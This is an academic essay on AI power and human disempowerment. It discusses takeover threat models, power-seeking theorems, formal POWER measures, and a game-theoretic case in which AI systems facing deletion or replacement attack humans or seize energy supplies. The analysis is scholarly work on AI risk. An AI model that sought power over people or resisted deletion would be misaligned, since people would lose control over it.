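Philip Pettit is the best-known living defender of this view. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax law that citizens can challenge in court and vote to repeal interferes with them without dominating them. A master who lets his slave do as he pleases still dominates him, because the master could start interfering at any time.

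In the permit case, if the system turns down an applicant without giving reasons, she can challenge the refusal only by getting the staff to put together a file. By Pettit's standard this is weak protection, even if the system has treated every applicant well so far. But the council or the supplier may be the one that dominates her, if either can change how the system decides.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this view to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Many researchers have responded by looking for ways to make the machines friendly. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom because they can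 contest what it does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Under the usual assumptions about superintelligence, people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI.

Sparrow argues that a guarantee of friendliness would not solve this. An AI system that never wants to harm people could still harm them if it wanted to, so they would live at its discretion. People would be free only if the system were unable to want to harm them. He doubts that designers could impose that limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with such a limit would count as an agent. Fixing the system's motives could also make a mistaken idea of people's interests permanent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

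Sparrow's argument implies that even the best outcome of building superintelligence is bad. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why this matters by comparing it to flying. People board planes although some crash, because the best and likeliest outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived, people could decide not to board without knowing the odds. Likewise, if Sparrow is right, people could decide not to build superintelligence without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

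Luck then applies the same reasoning to a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. People could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal, so God would dominate them too. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. A determined republican could accept that God's existence would be unwelcome. Other people might say that living under a perfectly good God would take away some of their freedom but would be worth it. If so, the parallel counts against Sparrow's conclusion about what to build, but not against his claim that people under a friendly superintelligence would have lost something.

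Bales grants Sparrow that if AI systems become very capable and numerous, run important military and economic systems, and use that position to gain wealth and political power, they could plausibly control people whenever they wished. He sees a possible exception if some AI systems cared about people and built institutions to restrain the others. But he considers the overall point fairly clear, so he turns to whether AI systems would actively use illegitimate power, which he finds harder to predict. He takes no position on whether Pettit and Sparrow are right, and says readers who deny that unused power disempowers anyone can focus on incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

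Setting the objection aside in this way does not answer it. Someone who accepts the republican view can argue from AI power to human loss without showing that AI systems would have any use for human workers or wish to harm people. But they must still show that AI systems would have enough power to escape human control. The republican view therefore does not support the premise that every gain in AI power brings a human loss. For example, a system that learns to read X-rays twice as fast gains power to do something without gaining the ability to interfere with patients' choices.

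### When AI systems would want power over people

Bales repairs the short argument in two ways. In one version, AI systems that seek power to do things also come to seek power over people, because people can do useful work, such as building the factories that make a system's chips, and because people left free might switch the system off or build a rival.

Whether this would amount to domination depends partly on the means the system uses. Suppose it hires ten thousand people to build a power station and pays them better than anyone else would. Allen's work points to two views of such cases. On the stricter view, power over people dominates them unless the powerful party uses it for their benefit, so this system dominates its workers because it uses its power only to get the station built. On the more lenient view, there is no domination if the workers do in fact benefit. Bales prefers the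 stricter view, and says that the benefits may outweigh the harm. But that view seems too strict for ordinary working life, since most building firms also hire people for the firm's own ends. On the more lenient view, domination becomes likely only if the system does better by using means that harm people, most obviously force.

Trade might serve a power-seeking AI system better than conquest. Countries sometimes go to war for what others produce, but they often buy it, because war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. People attacked by an AI system would try to shut it down, using whatever other AI systems they controlled. If several powerful AI systems existed, people could ally with some of them against the rest. Trade does not remove the danger, since whoever controls jobs or credit can use them to coerce others. But anyone arguing that AI power leads to human loss would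 then have to explain how trade would disempower people, which is harder than explaining how conquest would.

The argument also depends on AI systems whose abilities fall within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak can't get power over people. One that is far more capable than people would have no reason to control them, because it could do all the work better itself and would face no threat from them. The middle range might not exist, because any system able to take control of people might already be too capable to need them. If it does exist, AI that improves gradually should pass through it, but people's loss of power might be temporary, with the system leaving them alone once it no longer needs them. They could still be in danger then, since a system with no use for people has one less reason to avoid harming them.

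These two conditions may conflict. In the middle range, people are useful enough to be worth controlling, which also makes them worth hiring, and their retaliation would be dangerous. Bales says this balance might favour trade, but he thinks there are probably cases where one group's labour is valuable and force is still the most efficient way to get it.

Domination would not automatically bring incapacitation or disenfranchisement. A system protecting itself might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and daily life could go on much as before. Bales thinks that for people to lose much more than that, the system would probably need broad goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. He compares two stock-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, while the other has to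 make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how. The first has no use for the whole economy. The second could lead to both losses, because it might work people as hard as it could, treat even slight interference as a threat, and try to direct civilisation's resources towards its goal.

Narrow goals do not guarantee safety. If seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of systems with modest goals might seize it together and share the results, as the easiest way to achieve all their goals. Many separate systems could also each take a little influence from people without any of them aiming for the combined effect. Bales mentions both possibilities but leaves the second for other work because it is hard to predict how large numbers of systems would interact.

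### When AI systems take or spoil what people need

In the other repaired argument, AI systems gain power to do things, and people lose power as a side effect, even though the systems have no interest in controlling them.

AI systems can gain power at human expense through how they acquire resources. A company that invents a better mining method may leave more metal for everybody, while a thief gains only what the owner loses. A more common case falls between these two, where nobody steals anything, but there is only so much good land or cheap electricity and whoever arrives first gets it. AI systems can also reduce human power through how they use the resources they have. Bales quotes the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons a forest determines what later generations will be able to do there.

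This argument works even if AI systems have nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance, so it doesn't depend on a middle range of capability. It does depend on scarcity and, for a large loss, usually on broad goals as well. A system with a modest task will need modest resources, but one that always has a use for more could leave people without what they need to live. Yudkowsky, one of the writers most worried about AI takeover, takes this to its limit by pointing out that human bodies are also made of atoms that an AI system could use. Bales calls the thought chilling, but adds that it relies on extreme goals and other disputable assumptions. He also notes that many modest systems could together take a lot, comparing them to locusts, which can strip a field although each eats very little.

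The same process could disenfranchise humanity by leaving people too little to build a civilisation with, or by leaving them comfortable in one corner of a galaxy that AI systems control. The second outcome could happen even if the AI systems were purely self-interested. If people had weapons that could survive a first attack and do great damage in return, such a system might decide that taking the Earth was not worth the risk.

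The table shows what each loss would mainly depend on if, as Bales assumes, AI systems gain a great deal of power and have no concern for human welfare.

| Loss | If AI systems seek power over people | If AI systems only seek power to do things |
|---|---|---|
| Domination, actively used | Middle-range capability; force working better than trade | Does not follow, unless they go on to use that power to control people |
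| Incapacitation | The same conditions, plus broad goals | Scarce resources and broad goals, or very many systems with modest goals |
| Disenfranchisement | The same conditions, plus broad goals | Broad goals that lead AI systems to take most resources or to direct civilisation themselves |
| Domination as Pettit defines it | Enough power that people can't check it, used or not | The same |

The table also depends on other assumptions. Bales lists ten claims, including that some AI systems will pursue goals, that people will be unable to make those goals safe, that such systems will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. He says that people could lose power on a large scale even if some of the claims were false, and that the loss would not be certain even if all were true. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying the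 probabilities of the ten claims. Scarcity, for example, could cause people to lose power even if trade always worked better than force.

Bales concludes that the case for expecting people to lose power is fairly strong if the assumptions made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right. They assume that AI systems will be far more capable than people, have broad goals and seek power without limit. Bales considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

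### Whether AI systems would seek power

Both repaired arguments assume the first premise. Carlsmith defends it by arguing that capable planners will find power useful, but two philosophers who have examined that reasoning accept too little of it to support either argument.

Tarsney represents an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals by imagining that the agent draws them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. When neither of two positions offers everything the other does, the agent's choice can still depend on what sort of goals it has drawn. A small version of his proof has four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one-in-three chance. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

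| | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good, three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants the power to prevent that outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome wants the power to promote it. No ranking of these two kinds of power can predict what both agents will do. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, would suit both equally well, which is why Tarsney finds power-seeking easier to predict when near-total control is within reach.

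Thorstad argues that the premise conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and the strongest is that it will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses all power. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack any such restraint.

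In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to show that for most possible goals, the best plan keeps options open and avoids being switched off. The argument works by counting the goals that favour each outcome. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and these outcomes get rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders and staying on is best in the other four, so "most" goals favour staying on.

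Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If designers replaced the single "off" state with eight harmless, inescapable states in which the agent counts sheep, one of those eight would be the best of the ten outcomes in 80 per cent of all orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the eight states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

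He also objects that the count includes goals that designers are unlikely to produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but it isn't luck that most people would help. Thorstad (2024) had already complained in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems make few assumptions about designers, and that such arguments treat AI systems as smart enough to defeat humanity but not smart enough to understand why they shouldn't.

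These objections show only that the theorems don't establish a strong tendency to seek power, so AI systems might still have one. Some of Thorstad's evidence is also weak. He asked a chatbot, GPT-4o, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is little evidence of what a system would do with money, tools and a long task. A system could also understand that something is wrong without caring about it, a distinction Thorstad draws himself.

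The first premise holds in a mild form. Thorstad does not find it surprising that AI agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, but he points out that an agent could do this to save the whales or benefit humanity. AI systems can also gain power without seeking it, as the permit system did when the city handed over its decisions. Doubts about power-seeking therefore weaken the case that AI systems will seize power more than the case that people will give it to them.

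Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that such an agent would try to disempower others. He suggests studying formally when agents with many different goals would benefit from disempowering others.

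## Calculating whether two parties' power can rise together

Tarsney's pizza friends each had absolute power over the same order because none of them would ever oppose another. Most parties sometimes oppose each other, and small mathematical models can show how that affects each one's power. Several build on POWER, a measure from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

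### Scoring what one agent can do

POWER, a version of power *to*, is the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent could get. Suppose a woman new to a town is equally likely to need a baker, a chemist or a post office on any given day. She scores 1 if she can reach the one she needs and 0 if she can't. A bus stop with a route to only one of them gives her a POWER of 1/3, one with routes to two gives 2/3, and one with routes to all three gives 1.

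In the original models, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. A goal is a rule, R, that assigns a reward to every state. The agent's POWER in state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards by making the best choices for goal R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into a weighted average, so an agent's POWER doesn't grow just because it looks further ahead.

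Suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and remain there gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If it has to come back after each visit to the second state, it can spend only every other step there, and its POWER is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

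These scores depend on which goals go into the average. If the newcomer needs the post office on eight days out of ten and each of the other two places on one day, the stop that serves only the post office gives her 0.8, and the stop that serves the other two places gives her 0.2. In the most extreme example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, an agent whose only goal is to be in the switched-off state has the most POWER when it is switched off. So anyone calculating whether people gained power from an AI system must first decide which human goals to count and how heavily to weight them.

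### Adding other agents

Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extended the measure to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Their example is a person working on a project with a team. She can get the best possible result for any goal if her colleagues do whatever she asks, and she gets the worst if they sabotage her. Usually they have their own aims, and her result is somewhere in between.

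Their definition therefore holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and takes the best that one agent could do in response:

POWER(i) = the average over i's goals of [the highest expected reward i could get from any action, given the others' strategies]

The main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total, c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

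An agent's best response to the others does at least as well as its current strategy, so the agent's POWER is at least as high as its expected reward. The expected rewards add up to c, so the agents' POWER must add up to at least c. If every agent is already playing a best response, each agent's POWER equals its expected reward and the sum is exactly c. Otherwise, the sum is higher.

### A game of pure rivalry

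In matching pennies, a human and an AI system each show heads or tails. The human scores 1 if the coins match, the AI scores 1 if they differ, and the loser scores 0, so c is 1. Each player has only one goal, so the calculation doesn't need to average over goals.

| Human plays | AI plays | Human's POWER | AI's POWER | Sum | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
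| Heads 80% of the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Heads 80% of the time | Always tails | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In the first row, neither player can beat 0.5 by switching strategy. In the second row, the human usually shows heads. The best she can get is still 0.5, but the AI could now win 80 per cent of the time by always showing tails. Judged by POWER alone, the AI has gained and the human has lost nothing, although the only change is that she has become easier to beat.

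In the third row, the AI exploits her habit. Her expected score drops to 0.2, yet her POWER doubles, because she could now win every round by switching to tails. The higher POWER would fairly describe a person who notices the pattern and can change her play, but not one who can't.

Stavrianos observes that total POWER tends to fall as players' strategies improve, because each loses the chance to profit from the other's mistakes. In the third row, however, the total rises because the AI's new strategy, though better against this particular opponent, is easy to exploit. The total falls to c only when neither player can exploit the other's strategy.

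At that point the game is zero-sum in the strict sense. Suppose both play well, and then the AI gets a camera that shows it the human's coin in a quarter of the rounds. It wins all of those rounds and half of the others. This extra information alone raises the AI's POWER from 0.5 to 0.625 and lowers the human's by the same amount, to 0.375.

Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. His proof supports this only for agents whose interests are completely opposed. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's write-up that it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals. The algebra still works because it requires only some way of scoring outcomes, but it can't show what a trained system would try to do.

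### A game of shared interests

Now suppose both players score 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If each randomly shows heads half the time, each has a POWER of 0.5. If they agree to always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, and the total rises from 1 to 2.

Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER is the sum of what each would have in the best case. This needs a further condition, because random play is also a Nash equilibrium of this game. A player who changes strategy alone still matches only half the time. Two players who want the same thing can therefore end up with half the POWER they would have if they had settled on a convention.

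The convention helps the human only while her goal stays the same. Suppose she needs the coins to match on heads on half of all days and on tails on the other half. If the AI always shows heads, she scores 1 on the first kind of day and 0 on the second, so her POWER is 0.5, no better than if the AI tossed its coin. If the AI waits to see her coin and copies it, her POWER is 1. Like the AI that always shows heads, a permit system that is good only at approving offices gives less power to a council that might change its mind.

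She also depends on the AI keeping to the convention. A stricter measure counts only what a party can guarantee. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) defines an *alpha power* as a set of outcomes for which a party has some action that keeps the result within the set, whatever the others do. No action by the human guarantees a match, so the convention doubles her POWER without giving her any new alpha power over matching.

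Alpha power is closer to Weber's idea of getting one's way even against resistance. It is the better measure if the AI's supplier could change how the AI behaves overnight. But it would be too strict for most of life. Hardly anyone can guarantee that a train will run, but people with a good train service can do more than people without one.

Few real cases are purely rival or purely shared. Stavrianos's follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a single number to measure where any game lies between these extremes, with the aim of predicting how scarce POWER would be in it. It tries several candidates without claiming that any is right. One is the covariance of the players' scores, which is positive when the scores tend to rise and fall together. But covariance is zero whenever both players make a fixed move, so two players who always match on heads would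 appear to have nothing in common.

### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) made an early attempt to measure these in-between cases by computer in *Instrumental convergence*, the last part of a three-part series. They simulated a human and an AI moving around a grid of cells. They first trained the human by finding the best way for it to act under each of many random goals. Then they froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI against it, on the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so quickly that human behaviour would seem fixed by comparison.

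The simulated human's POWER is the average reward it gets by keeping its old habits once the trained AI is present. Stavrianos and Turner instead define each agent's POWER using its best response. A human who could adapt to the AI would do at least as well as the simulated one, and perhaps much better, so the results apply to people who are slow to notice what has changed.

Harris and Suo began with a three-by-three grid and compared the POWER of two agents, a human and an AI, across all 81 combinations of positions. When the agents had identical goals, their POWER was identical. The human did slightly better with the AI in the central cell and itself in a corner than the other way round, because the AI made better use of the centre on the human's behalf. When the agents' goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to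 be bad for the other. Harris and Suo called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When they mixed identical and unrelated goals, the correlation stayed negative until the goals were identical in about a fifth of cases.

They then used a maze with 31 cells, keeping the goals unrelated. With γ at 0.1, so that the agents gave little weight to rewards beyond the next step, the human's POWER at one position was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction with more ways out. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER across the whole maze, with and without a rule against sharing a cell.

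| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made the short-sighted agents' interests slightly less opposed. They got in each other's way when they stood side by side, so both had more POWER when they kept apart. But the rule made the far-sighted agents' interests more opposed, because the AI could now block the exit from a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in the positions where it could trap the human there, and the human's POWER dropped sharply in those same positions. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9.

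The trapped human is a clear case of one agent's POWER being high because the other's is low. The correlations are weaker evidence. If the agents' POWER always added up to the same total, the correlation would be −1, so even at −0.54 there are still many positions in which both agents did fairly well or both did badly. The correlations are also calculated across positions rather than over time, and they count positions the agents would rarely reach as much as those they would reach often.

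A more serious problem is how Harris and Suo modeled "unrelated goals". They attached a random reward to every *combination* of positions, so the human's reward for standing in a given cell depended on where the AI was. Whenever the AI moved, the human faced a new set of rewards. If each agent had cared only about its own position, and they could pass through each other, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The rivalry in those runs therefore came from assuming that each agent cares about everything the other does. People do care about some of what AI systems do, such as using up a valley's water, but they are indifferent to much of it.

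Harris and Suo said their conclusions rested on anecdotal examples instead of a systematic investigation. They added that it would be good news if misalignment-by-default turned out to be less robust than they thought.

### Influence instead of goals

Some later models measure *empowerment*, the greatest influence an agent's actions could have on what it later observes. This avoids the need to choose a set of goals. Empowerment is usually measured in bits. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of four distinguishable results has 2 bits. If another agent's interference reduces those four distinguishable results to two, the first agent has 1 bit.

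In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's actions as noise that interferes with the others' control. They look for an equilibrium in which no agent could increase its empowerment by changing how it spreads its own effort, and then let each agent act to increase its empowerment. In one experiment, they joined two simulated pendulums with a tendon. When one pendulum was much stronger, it came to dominate the other, but when their strengths were similar, the two cooperated. Neither pendulum had the goal of helping or harming the other, so the outcome depended on the balance of strength between them. It would be rash to apply this directly to people and AI systems, because pendulums can't bargain, make rules or refuse to be joined. But it suggests that the same motive can lead to either domination or cooperation,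 and that a growing gap in ability could turn cooperation into domination.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations can shape what it does, and proves that one side's empowerment equals the other side's plasticity. If a person and an AI system interact only with each other, the system's influence over the person is therefore the same quantity as the person's openness to influence by the system.

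They also show that the information the two sides share is the sum of the influence running each way. That total can grow, for example if a person who used to get one message a week from a system begins to have long conversations with it. Each side can then gain influence over the other, as Baldwin described between states. But the total is limited in any given exchange. If each side sends ten yes-or-no messages, they can't share more than ten bits of information. If the system's messages completely determine ten otherwise unpredictable replies from the person, the system's influence over the person accounts for all ten bits, leaving none for the person's influence over the system. Their result covers influence within the exchange, not what either side can do elsewhere, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice exactly may still end up able to do far more than before.

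A calculation that covers only two agents may also miss losses to a third. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) puts a bystander on the grid with an assistant and its user, and finds layouts in which the assistant disempowers the bystander by helping the user.

### Choosing a scale

Whether a change counts as zero-sum can depend on the scales used to measure the two parties' power. In matching pennies, doubling the points the AI gets for a win doesn't change what either player wants or should do, but the scores no longer add up to a constant.

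*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assigns a power of log₂ k to a person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, so each doubling of the number of goals adds 1. Suppose we score an AI system the same way, and it goes from 32 attainable goals to 64 while a person goes from 4 to 2. If we count goals, the system gains 32 and the person loses 2, so the change is strongly positive-sum. On the logarithmic scale, the system gains 1 and the person loses 1, so the same change is zero-sum.

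On both scales, the system gained power and the person lost it, and the same would be true on any scale that counts more goals as more power. So we can often tell whether each party's power rose even when we can't tell whether the total did.

Even one person's net gain or loss of power can be unclear, though, if she has gained some abilities and lost others. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares someone who is wealthy but housebound with someone who is poor but can go anywhere. Each can do things the other can't, so ranking their power takes some further input, such as a judgement of how much each ability is worth. Likewise, we can't calculate whether the planning officer's power rose or fell until someone decides how much her free afternoons matter relative to her lost say over refusals.

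## Judging whether circumstances make one side's gain the other's loss

In the models, whether one side's gain is the other's loss depends on the circumstances. Two players who settle on a convention both gain, while an agent that can block a corridor gains because the other can't get out. Nobody can calculate these gains and losses for a whole city, but someone judging a real AI system can find out which resources it uses, whether it would do better by force or by trade, and whether anyone still needs the people it works alongside.

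### Fixed and producible resources

When a data-centre company buys all the water rights in a valley, the farmers lose water because the river carries only so much. Nobody has to go without if the company buys an accounting program, since the seller can make another copy. The supply of most things AI systems use is easier to increase than the water in a river but harder to increase than copies of a program.

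Knowledge is like the program in that one side can share it and still have it. If an AI system works out how to make a vaccine, people can use the method too. If the system's owner keeps the method secret, people miss out on a gain but don't lose anything they had. The exception is knowledge that can be used against people, such as a way to break into their bank.

Positions of authority are more like the river. A city can build more houses, but it can't give two people the final say over the same application, and appointing another chief planner would only split the job. People can take turns, though, as parties do in Haugaard's account of elections, so it matters whether the position will come up again. A council that signs a one-year contract for its permit system can take the decisions back next year, but it probably can't if it signs for fifteen years and dismisses its planners.

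The supply of computing power is fixed today but can grow over time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, a millionfold increase, along with a far more speculative estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the distant future. An AI system that takes over a thousand chips can therefore leave people short this year, because a chip factory takes years to build, but the shortage is not permanent.

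A temporary shortage can do permanent damage. Suppose new data centres triple a tomato grower's electricity bill for three years, until a new power station brings the price back down. If she sold her greenhouses in the second year, the lower price comes too late to save her business. So it helps to ask how long a shortage will last and whether the people it forces out will be able to return.

A shortage can also take years to appear. Suppose AI systems use 10 of a country's 100 units of electricity, leaving 90 for people. If supply grows by 5 per cent a year and AI use grows by 20 per cent a year, people have 101 units after ten years, and the country could report throughout that decade that AI was taking nothing from anyone. After fifteen years, people have 54 units.

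*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable, even as the economy produced more overall and some things, such as entertainment, became very cheap. Restrepo expects advanced AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. This is more plausible for energy than for land. Better crops and taller buildings let each hectare feed and house more people, but they don't help a farmer who wants to stay in a particular valley.

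### Force or trade

Even when a resource is scarce, the side that wants it can offer to buy it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to work out when AI systems and people would trade instead of fighting, and how the law could help. Their two players are humans and AI systems. In the game, the AI systems have goals that people don't share, plan strategically and are roughly as capable as people, so a fight would be risky for both sides.

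Under current law, an AI system is its maker's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of a company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company is better off deleting the first system, and the government would back the company if the system resisted. A system that foresees this has a reason to act against the company and anyone who might help it. In the game, each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

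| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000; AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000; AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0; AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000; AI 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a side that doesn't fight, and 1,000 instead of 0 against one that does. So both attack and each get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 from peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A one-sided attack by the AI systems is worse than zero-sum because, compared with peace, they gain 2,000 and humans lose 3,000.

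Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, but the dilemma depends on assumptions behind them, such as that attacking is better than having to defend. They accept that the situation could be modeled in other ways, and chose this model partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One possible remedy is to forbid people from deleting AI systems while still letting people put them to work. In one example, the AI systems get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. But this only divides up a fixed 5,000. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999, no division could give AI systems more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. And because each gain for the AI systems is a loss for humans, the systems would have reason to doubt that humans would keep their word.

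Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Without contracts, a buyer does best to take the goods and keep her money, so a sensible seller never delivers. Once a court can make her pay, both gain from the sale. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, but they could not enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to bring a case.

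In the game, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the bargains can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has 5,001, more than it could have seized.

Contract rights add a peaceful outcome that neither side would want to leave, but they don't make peace certain. The violent outcome remains possible because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help here too, by giving the two sides shared expectations of what each will do.

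They also suggest that if future gains count for less than present ones, it would take more bargains for peace to outweigh the gain from attacking. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. To exceed 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent per bargain, which is easy for sides that trade every hour and hard for sides that trade once a year. The model also keeps the prize at 5,000 however rich trade makes the two sides, although in reality a richer victim would have more to seize.

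### A much stronger party

A party that could win easily might have no reason to keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept that this applies to what they call high-power AI systems, which may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. Their argument applies to a middle range of capability, much like Bales's Goldilocks zone, but they think this range could extend well beyond the point where AI systems do every job better than people.

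Their reason is *comparative advantage*. Alice, a tax lawyer, bills her clients 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while her accountant Betty takes an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth 500 dollars. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better, to save its own capacity for something it values more.

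AI systems can copy themselves, so they are likely to run short of chips or energy before time. If chips are scarce, hiring people makes sense, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, supporting people uses energy the systems need. Salib and Goldstein say the systems would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Even when chips are the scarce resource, comparative advantage implies only that an AI system gains something by trading with people, not that it gains more than it would by robbing them. Suppose people own land and power stations worth 10,000 to the system, and seizing them would use up resources worth 500. If the system gains 3 from each bargain with people, it would need at least 3,167 bargains to do better by trading. A system with a large enough lead might also need almost no resources to seize them.

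There is evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could hurt each other and had to go on living side by side, so we can infer little from the findings about a party that could win without losing anything.

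Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy Jewish merchants, even though this damaged the country's trade, and the king could do little to stop it. They use the case to show that contract rights are worth little to people whom others may freely harm. It also casts doubt on treating each side as a single player, because the inquisitors kept what they seized while others bore most of the losses.

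A side that expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to attack while it can still win. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their abilities private, because a sudden jump in their strength could undo their bargain with humans.

### When nobody needs people any more

In both the attack and the bargain, AI systems have goals of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power even if no AI system sought it.

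Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. A café tries to make coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. If a rival replaces its staff with AI and cuts its prices, the café has to do the same. When this happens across an economy, people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want. Young people also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them harder to employ and increases reliance on AI.

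States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Such a state can ignore most of its citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

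The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed human believers to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could spread and act on ideas by themselves, that limit would disappear.

The planning office is a small example. While the council relied on its planners, it had to take some notice of them, because they could argue over a bad policy or work slowly. No rule gave the planners this influence, and they lost it without anyone having to take it away when the city no longer needed them.

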